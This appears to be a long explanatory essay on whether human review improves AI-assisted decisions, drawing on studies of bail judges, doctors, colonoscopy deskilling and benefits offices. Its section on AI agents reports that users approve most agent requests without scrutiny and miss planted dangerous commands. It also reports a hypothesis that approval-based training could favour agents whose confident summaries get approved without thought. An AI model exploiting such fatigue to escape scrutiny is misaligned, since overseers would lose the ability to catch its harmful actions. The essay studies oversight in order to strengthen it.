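When the machine is poor, review by the caseworkers clearly improves accuracy. At an error rate of 1%, it does so only if they wrongly override fewer than about one in 330 correct recommendations. A better machine leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to override by mistake, so review becomes harder to justify by accuracy alone. If the caseworkers responded to a better machine by becoming half as likely to override any recommendation, c and f would both halve, and review would still add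 more errors than it removed. Whether review improves accuracy depends on how well they can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one.

Put more simply, review of a yes-or-no decision helps if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 150 of the caseworkers' 340 overrides (44%) were right.

The rule gives every error equal weight, but the office may consider some errors worse than others. Suppose all 150 corrected errors were wrongful refusals, all 190 new ones were wrongful payments, and the office considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad. Review would then prevent 600 units of harm and cause 190. The result also depends on what counts as an error. Since the hospital refusal followed the rulebook, a caseworker who overrode it out of fairness would add to f. An office that wants such exceptions has to count them as correct before applying the rule. There may also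 be reasons unrelated to accuracy for having people decide. Finally, the calculation is for staff reviewing every claim. If the machine passed them only the doubtful ones, e would be higher among the claims they saw.

Suppose the same caseworkers would make 1,000 errors a month without the machine. With it they make 540, which is far fewer but still slightly more than the machine would make alone. This is augmentation without synergy, the result researchers have most often found.

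### What hundreds of experiments show

Researchers combine experiments that measure performance in different ways by converting each result to a common scale, such as Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If one group averages 70 points on a test with a typical spread of 10, a g of 0.5 means the other group averages about 75.

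Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks, so e in the break-even rule was the same for both. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They added 4 more errors per 100 reviews than they corrected, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. People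 classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, and corrected 17 more errors per 100 pictures than they added.

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This would explain results that averaging the abilities of person and machine cannot, since an average can never exceed the better of the two.

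The type of task mattered too. Combining people with AI reduced performance in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). It seemed to improve performance in creation tasks such as writing (g = 0.19), but this estimate came from only 34 results and the gain could have been chance. The difference between the two types was statistically significant. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in the benefits office. Only three experiments divided the task in advance and gave each part to the person or the AI.

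Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so the findings might not have held for systems that converse and explain themselves. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis*. The update covers only generative AI, includes almost none of the earlier studies, and draws 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). They again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

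The second figure rests on much less evidence, 171 results from 54 experiments, because few experimenters also test the AI by itself. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20 but remained significant. The confidence intervals for the 2024 figure (−0.23) and the 2026 figure (−0.35) overlap widely, so the drop doesn't show that collaboration is getting worse. The comparison also slightly understates how well the combination does. Researchers compare it with either people alone or the AI alone, whichever scored better, and luck has probably raised that score a little.

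AI improved people's performance most in experiments where the AI alone outperformed people alone. The AI's advantage was concentrated in decision tasks, while people and AI performed more alike on creation tasks. Augmentation and synergy were both greater in experiments that divided the work between person and machine. Crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit online for small payments, benefited less than other participants. These patterns are exploratory because Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature of the experiments separately and did not correct for the number of tests. A feature that appears to help may just be common in experiments that succeeded for other reasons.

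Both analyses also pool very different experiments. A statistic called I² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. It was 97.7% for synergy in the 2024 analysis, and 93.8% for synergy and 92.9% for augmentation in the 2026 analysis. An average over such varied results is little help in predicting results in any particular office. The experiments also measured different outcomes, including speed and creative quality as well as accuracy.

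Unusually, AI agents did most of the work on the update. They examined 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts, included 420 papers after looking for the full texts, and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent built on another company's model re-examine 30 per stage. That agent agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These are small checks, and the two models may make the same mistakes. The selection also leaves out unpublished work and anything not in English. Among the studies of augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results were never published. If so, the estimate of 0.53 is too high. For synergy, the same test found no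 significant sign of this.

### Judges who override a risk score

Volunteers in an experiment may not behave like officials who decide real cases. The most detailed field study of overrides comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or facing a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including about 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

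Comparing outcomes alone would be unfair to lenient judges, because a judge who releases more defendants will usually see more of them miss court, even if she predicts as well as anyone. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 83 whom the algorithm ranked safest. This separates a judge's skill at prediction from her view of how much risk is acceptable.

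The economists also couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random within a given shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Because the judges released different shares of them, the economists could estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved by extrapolating from misconduct rates under different judges.

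On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in years of experience and political affiliation, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

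This is strong evidence against giving every reviewer the same freedom to override, at least in that court. It applies less directly to decisions with several aims. By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, the same thing the algorithm predicted. When officials are allowed to weigh other things, an override that looks like a bad prediction may serve a different purpose.

Evidence from other courts is less favourable to algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which judges saw a risk assessment in some cases but not in others. Seeing the assessment did not make their decisions to impose cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, made the decisions less accurate. The two studies concern different tools, decisions and definitions of error,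 so they don't contradict each other. Together they show that an office cannot assume its algorithm is more accurate than the people using it just because an algorithm was more accurate elsewhere.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than the information it gives about the defendant. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. She suggests that they made mistakes less damaging to the judges, who could point to the algorithm if a released defendant offended. Across the wider literature, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude in *Man and Machine* that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Both findings can be true because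 marginal cases are only part of a judge's work.

Outside the courts, the evidence is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires. They also cite work by Finkelstein and others showing that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines. This may be because they know more, which would mean that some departures from a rule reflect expertise.

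### Doctors who consult a language model

Trials of doctors using language models mostly reproduce the pattern in the meta-analyses. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, to make up to ten difficult diagnoses from written cases. Participants were randomly assigned to work alone or with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three. Unaided participants were right in 37.2% of cases, those with GPT-5's suggestions in 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone in 77.1%.

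Bentegeac and colleagues compare their results with two earlier trials. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. Those with access to a language model scored two points higher than those without, but *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that the difference was not statistically significant. In the second, by Everett and colleagues, doctors followed one of two structured ways of working with the AI.

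| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The scores measure different things and aren't comparable between rows. Within each row, doctors using the AI scored lower than the AI alone. They still gained from using it, except perhaps in the first trial. Preparation may help. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, doctors who had first taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a model, compared with 42.6% for those without one. The least experienced can gain the most. Among 68 medical students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, those with a language model made the right diagnosis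 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

Trials that use written cases are not enough to conclude that hospitals should remove the doctors. A written case gives the machine tidy, relevant facts, usually about a single disease, and the trial doesn't measure the work a person did to gather them. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of clinical studies in which language models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Breast screening, where machines have read images from real patients, offers a closer test of how to divide the work.

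### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

People working with a machine can do worse than the machine alone because they reject its correct answers, and they can fail to improve on it because they accept its wrong ones. In the kidney trial, the problem was mainly that people rejected correct answers. Participants in the AI group answered each case, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answer. In 178 cases their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but they corrected only 85 of these. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

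These figures resemble c and f but measure something else, because doctors in the kidney trial answered before seeing the machine's advice, whereas in the benefits office the machine answers first and a person decides whether to override it. The 85 corrections therefore show how often doctors accepted good advice, not how often they caught the machine's errors. It is reassuring that the advice spoiled only one answer, but GPT-5's answers probably matched most of the 69, so there were few chances for it to mislead anyone.

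An experiment on mammograms comes closer to measuring c. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. It fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

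This is a fairly clear case of automation bias, because the same people could usually rate mammograms correctly. But the conditions were artificial. A real product that was wrong in 30% of cases would soon lose its users' trust, and the readers knew that no patient depended on their ratings. The figures therefore aren't a forecast of what happens in a clinic, but they do show how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence trained people.

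Improving the machine may even make the bias worse. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. If this holds elsewhere, c falls as e falls, and the table above overstates the benefit of reviewing very accurate machines.

People can be too sceptical of automated advice in one setting and too trusting in another. In a study by Agarwal and others, also summarised by Margondai and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, though both came partly from the same evidence. Telling staff to trust the machine more, or less, would therefore help only if the office already knew which mistake staff were making.

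### When an explanation helps

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining the machine's output helps reviewers catch more errors, as many designers hope. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar association with synergy. The change might reflect better explanations from newer systems, or it might equally reflect other features of the experiments that include explanations, since explanations were not randomly assigned across the 420 papers.

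The break-even rule suggests that explanations could also improve accuracy merely by persuading caseworkers to defer to the machine, without helping them spot errors. If explanations in the benefits office made caseworkers half as likely to override any recommendation, right or wrong, they would fix 75 errors and add 95, for a total of 520 instead of 540. A researcher who compared these caseworkers with unaided ones would record more augmentation, but only because the caseworkers interfered less with a machine that was more accurate than they were. The total would still be higher than the 500 errors the machine would make without review.

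For the caseworker to be more accurate than the machine, its explanations have to help her tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They are most likely to do so when she can check them faster than she could redo the work. "Refuse, because the form arrived on 14 March and the deadline was 10 March" directs her to a date stamp she can read in seconds. "Refuse, because the overall pattern of evidence suggests ineligibility" gives her nothing to check. If explanations of the first kind raised c from 30% to 50% and left f at 2%, she and her colleagues would fix 250 errors and add 190, and the total number of errors would fall to 440. Even a good explanation covers only what the machine considered. In the hospital case, the statement about the deadline is true but would not lead anyone to the doctor's note.

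### When people know something the machine doesn't

Reviewers are most likely to improve on a machine when they have relevant information that it lacks. Angelova and colleagues found that good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the facts the algorithm used, but they used other information differently. In a survey on what mattered in setting monetary bail, the better judges emphasised mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race.

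The worse judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case. After hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in outcomes. Private information therefore helped some judges and misled others. Sarbin's study had already shown that counsellors who have an interview and a thick file don't necessarily make better forecasts than those based on two numbers.

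Angelova and colleagues think that teaching judges which facts to look for might improve their overrides. Grove and Meehl's account of the electroshock scale suggests that what people notice could also be put into the formula. For example, a caseworker who learns that a claimant was in hospital could add it to the system's inputs. If the office's rules don't yet cover a circumstance, an override may be the only way to take it into account.

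Grove and Meehl ask clinicians who assume they are among the few who beat the formula to show a track record. A benefits office could compile one for its reviewers. Margondai and colleagues propose planting known errors among the machine's outputs and counting how many the reviewers find, which gives an estimate of c. For a yes-or-no decision, the office could also take 100 past overrides and have an experienced official decide each claim afresh, without telling her which answer was the machine's and which was the caseworker's. If she agreed with the caseworkers in only 44, the overrides would be adding more errors than they removed. The office could then check the results for each caseworker, since one of them might still have been right almost every time.

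## Can people keep the skill and attention that review demands?

A caseworker who catches 30% of the machine's errors this year may not catch 30% next year, because spending her days checking recommendations instead of deciding claims can change how well she checks. Engineers met this problem in control rooms and cockpits long before offices had AI. In the classic account, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on its human operator, who is also less prepared to help.

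### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. They give the machine the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operators, who then have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while novices overshoot and make the output swing around the target. An expert who has only watched a machine for years may have become a novice again. Yet operators take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

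The operator's knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge adds that this knowledge develops only when people act and see the results, so a classroom course can't replace that experience. The operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and she warned that later generations would not have their skills.

An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to develop that feel. Operators perform worse when they have lost both skill and awareness of the situation, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

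Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, an operator has no good way to check those decisions one by one.

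Suppose the benefits office has seven reviewers. Each sees about 1,430 of the 10,000 monthly claims and spends a minute on each claim. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that they still catch 30% of the errors.

| Machine's error rate | Errors among her claims each month | Reading time per error | Errors she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 71 | 20 minutes | 21 a month |
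| 1% | About 14 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 4 a month |
| 0.1% | Between one and two | About 17 hours | One every ten weeks |

At a 5% error rate, mistakes are frequent enough to give a reviewer a reason to look, and she can learn from the ones she finds. At 0.1%, she catches about five a year, too few to learn much from. This is why Bainbridge thinks the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training.

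Unlike a control room operator, a caseworker can let a claim wait while she reads the file, so she doesn't need fast reactions or half an hour of preparation. But she gets no alarm like the one that usually warns an operator of a failing plant, because a wrong refusal looks just like a right one.

Reviewers can stop paying attention, lose their skill, or never acquire it. A caseworker who has stopped paying attention could still spot a misread document if told that the file contained an error. One who has lost her skill would need retraining first, and one who only ever learned to approve recommendations would need to learn the job. The evidence is a good deal stronger for some of these problems than for others.

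### Attention over a working day

Some of the best field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, sorted 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by their place in the doctor's day. With software that issued alerts, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three examinations and 39.9% of later ones. Without it, the figures were 39.4% and 40.9%. Ordinary tiredness should have lowered the later rate with or without the software, so Huang and colleagues suspect that the doctors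 gradually stopped responding to the alerts. The observational study, reported in a conference abstract, did not randomly assign patients to early or late slots. Still, if later patients had had fewer adenomas, the rate without the software should also have fallen.

The Montreal doctors may have seen too many signals, unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who saw too few. Repeated exposure to good advice may also weaken attention. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people relied more over time on assistants that gave direct answers. When the assistant later gave wrong guidance, they missed even obvious errors. He gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

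### Skills that people once had

The best-known evidence that AI causes experts to lose skill comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors there, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. In the three months before they had AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

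This was a before-and-after comparison, with no group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't show that AI caused the fall. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to treat more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that the patients before and after probably differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed.

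Even with AI switched on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. A heavier workload or a change in patients would easily explain this, but the doctors' own performance could also have fallen by more than the AI added. The result also depends heavily on a few people. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women. It fell less among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance.

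If AI did cause the fall, lost practice is an unlikely reason, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that the result surprised Romańczyk, who also blamed overreliance. If these explanations are right, the Polish study is evidence about attention as much as skill.

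Later work has been more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rates before and after were about the same. For the six experienced doctors, the three rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

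Pedersen and colleagues planned this trial in advance, but it also lacked a comparison group, and some of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

An October 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a longer study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at a single hospital over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. The researchers included developers of the AI system, which is a reason for some caution.

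None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without, and the Polish and Norwegian studies involved 19 and 13 doctors. Thousands of examinations don't make up for having so few doctors, because the question is whether doctors change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. So it remains unproven that using AI makes experienced doctors worse at working without it. But a doctor using this software still steers the camera and inspects the bowel herself. A caseworker who reads only the machine's summary gets much less practice, so the reassuring results may not apply to her.

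### Skills that people never learn

Researchers can run better experiments on beginners. They let a randomly chosen group use AI while everyone learns something, then test everyone without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several of these experiments, and their results conflict.

When Shen and Tamkin asked professional software engineers to learn an unfamiliar code library, those with AI did not finish significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later quiz, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. In trials with 1,222 participants in total, AI improved people's performance while they had it but harmed it by about 0.4 standard deviations after they lost access. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned.

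In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes found the opposite of Shen and Tamkin. In their supervised experiment with 211 people, those with access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later unaided test, and most of the gain remained a week later. One session of study without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, so AI access added about a quarter of that. AI access also made people more likely to break the rules on the first test, so part of that day's gain may not have been learning.

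Shen and Tamkin, Fan and colleagues, and Contractor and Reyes assigned access to AI at random, so access probably caused the differences they found. A likely reason their results disagree is that participants used the AI differently. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, participants who asked it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access. Shen and Tamkin found a similar difference between engineers who engaged with the AI and those who delegated to it. In the trials with 1,222 participants, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

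Observational studies also struggle to separate the effects of using AI from differences between the people who use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask an AI for help during the middle phase. Those who asked for help went on to solve 3.42 puzzles a minute unaided, against 3.86 for those who didn't, but weaker solvers may ask for more help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite programming competitions. Those competitions may select people who use AI to practise more rather than less.

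These experiments give a reason to worry more about new reviewers than about experienced ones, although a quiz about a code library is weak evidence of what a caseworker will know after two years in a benefits office. A recruit who sees a recommendation on every file can get through the day without working out a claim herself, and in the experiments this kind of delegation was associated with poor learning. Bainbridge's concern about later generations applies to these recruits too.

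### When an agent asks for approval

AI agents make the reviewer's job harder because they carry out long chains of steps, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. Many agents ask the user to approve each risky step. The user may not understand a command well enough to judge it, and the next request can arrive seconds later. People do a lot of this work. Anthropic says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

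Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user must judge whether each step is safe while trying to finish her own task. The agent produces plans and records faster than she can read them. After many harmless requests, she develops "approval fatigue" and stops looking closely at what she approves. She then loses track of what the agent is doing and, over time, loses the skills she would need to step in.

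Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever is short and confident, training may favour agents that produce short, confident summaries, which are even easier to approve without thought.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine gives people results to evaluate, they argue, while an agent needs them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. They accept that better explanations and records would help, but not that these would solve the problem, because a tired user would still have to concentrate to read them.

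The argument is strongest for fatigue within a session. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and mixed results from colonoscopy and learning experiments weaken the claim of lasting skill loss.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the most direct data on fatigue. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single step. Most of these steps are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

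These testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so users at work may be more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect the kind of person who gets through 50 requests, unless Anthropic placed the dangerous command at random. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most of the requests with an automated check. Even so, testers caught very few of the dangerous commands, which were meant to be obvious.

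### Supervising less, or more selectively?

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions, but they may be choosing better moments to step in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to watching and intervening when necessary.

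Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single steps. A plan is easier to understand than a command and a mistake in it does more harm, so users may be sensibly focusing their limited attention on plans. But people can also reject a plan without finding an error, because they would prefer a different one.

The Decoder is more sceptical, pointing out that experienced users don't intervene much more often and still leave the agent alone in about 91% of turns. The figures also compare people who kept using the tool with people who had just started, and the two groups may give it different tasks. A more fundamental problem is that an interruption rate doesn't measure whether users interrupted at the right time. Anthropic could test this by planting dangerous steps in the sessions of new and experienced users and comparing how many each group stopped.

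Selective review can help reviewers stay attentive as well as save time. Suppose a caseworker faces 14 errors in 1,430 claims and reads only 286 of the claims closely. If she chooses well and those 286 include 11 of the errors, she sees one error in every 26 claims she reads, instead of one in about 100. If the errors are scattered evenly, she sees only about three of them. She could easily skip the hospital claim, because a missed deadline looks like a routine refusal.

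### Practice, breaks and planted errors

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, giving them time on a simulator. Since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, she thought training should teach general problem-solving strategies. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people who oversee AI should regularly do the underlying work without it.

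The colonoscopy studies partly test this idea. Okumura's doctors kept doing some examinations without AI for three years, and their unaided detection did not fall. The Polish doctors also alternated between examinations with and without AI, but their unaided detection fell. Neither study compared doctors who had regular unaided practice with doctors who had none, so the case for practice still depends mostly on psychological research on how skills fade.

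Practising without AI may not always reduce performance. In Montreal, doctors did about as well without AI as with it from their fourth examination of the day onwards. If that pattern is real, the hospital could switch the AI off after each doctor's third examination of the day, giving doctors daily practice while missing few or no additional adenomas. Huang and colleagues did not test this schedule.

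In the benefits office, each reviewer could practise by deciding one claim in 20 from the original file before seeing the recommendation. At ten minutes each, these roughly 72 claims would take her about 12 hours a month and increase her total reading time by nearly half. The office would still have people who can decide claims themselves, and recruits would learn how. Regular tests without AI could also show who has the skill, which records of AI-assisted work can't do reliably.

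Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that breaks might help, but the study didn't include any. Even if a break fully restored the testers' attention, they would presumably return to catching only about 17% of dangerous commands, so breaks alone would not have made them good reviewers.

Anthropic tested an automated check to reduce the workload. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers saw, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. A user who no longer faces dozens of requests can concentrate on the few that matter. But Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. This leaves them with rare, difficult cases and less routine practice, much as Bainbridge described.

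Margondai and colleagues propose planting errors to measure reviewers' performance, which could also help keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. If the machine is wrong in 0.1% of claims, one reviewer would get 20 real errors in about 14 months. Planting 20 a month would give her something to find, and the office could give her a break or retraining if her catch rate fell. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can reveal poor attention, but not that they improve it. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The office could reduce that risk by telling the reviewer soon afterwards which errors it had planted. It would also have to correct any she missed before a letter went out.

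## Are some decisions owed to a human, whatever the machine's accuracy?

Suppose the benefits office buys a system that gets 500 of the month's 10,000 claims wrong, when even alert and skilled caseworkers would get 1,000 wrong. Accuracy then gives the office no reason to have a person decide. Several philosophers and lawyers think people should still get a human decision when enough is at stake.

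It isn't obvious what counts as a human decision, because people choose every system's purpose, training data and settings. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that a right to one means something only if it requires a person's judgement after the machine has classified somebody. A human could settle each case, or hear an appeal only if the affected person objects to the machine's decision. Some arguments for human involvement support neither arrangement, only the need for a good explanation.

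Three decisions help to test the arguments. A parking fine costs little and depends on facts that are easy to check. A disability claim can determine whether someone can afford the rent, and the office has to decide what counts as being able to work. A prison sentence takes away years of someone's life and expresses blame.

### Bearing the weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that handing over life-altering decisions degrades human dignity even when the machine gets them right. Her main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

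1. People owe one another "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that every human moral agent deserves simply for being one.
2. When a judge, a doctor or a fellow citizen makes a life-altering decision about someone, this respect requires a person to bear its moral weight. She must endorse the decision as her own, aware of what it will mean for that particular life.
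3. An AI system can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and doesn't share the vulnerability that lets people feel compassion for one another.
4. Leaving such a decision to a machine therefore fails to respect the person it affects.

Susienka thinks that people who hand over decisions also lose practice at moral judgement. She follows the philosopher John Dewey, who held that democracy depends on citizens taking responsibility for the values they live by. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence may start to question the law that requires it, but nobody has that prompt if a machine passes the sentence.

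One objection is that a machine already treats people as equals if it holds everyone to the same standard. Susienka replies that a defendant also needs the judge to see him as an equal, which a uniform standard doesn't ensure. She doubts that having an official sign off the machine's output would solve this, because officials have little incentive to override it and may end up taking the blame for a system they only partly control.

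Having a human sign each decision may not be enough, as a plan for unemployment claims in Nevada shows. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes an AI tool that would read the hearing transcript and documents and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would sign if she agreed. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Disagreeing would bring the referee extra work and scrutiny, because she would have to revise the document and the state's employment department would then investigate the discrepancy. She would formally make each decision, but five minutes would leave her little time to consider what it means for the claimant.

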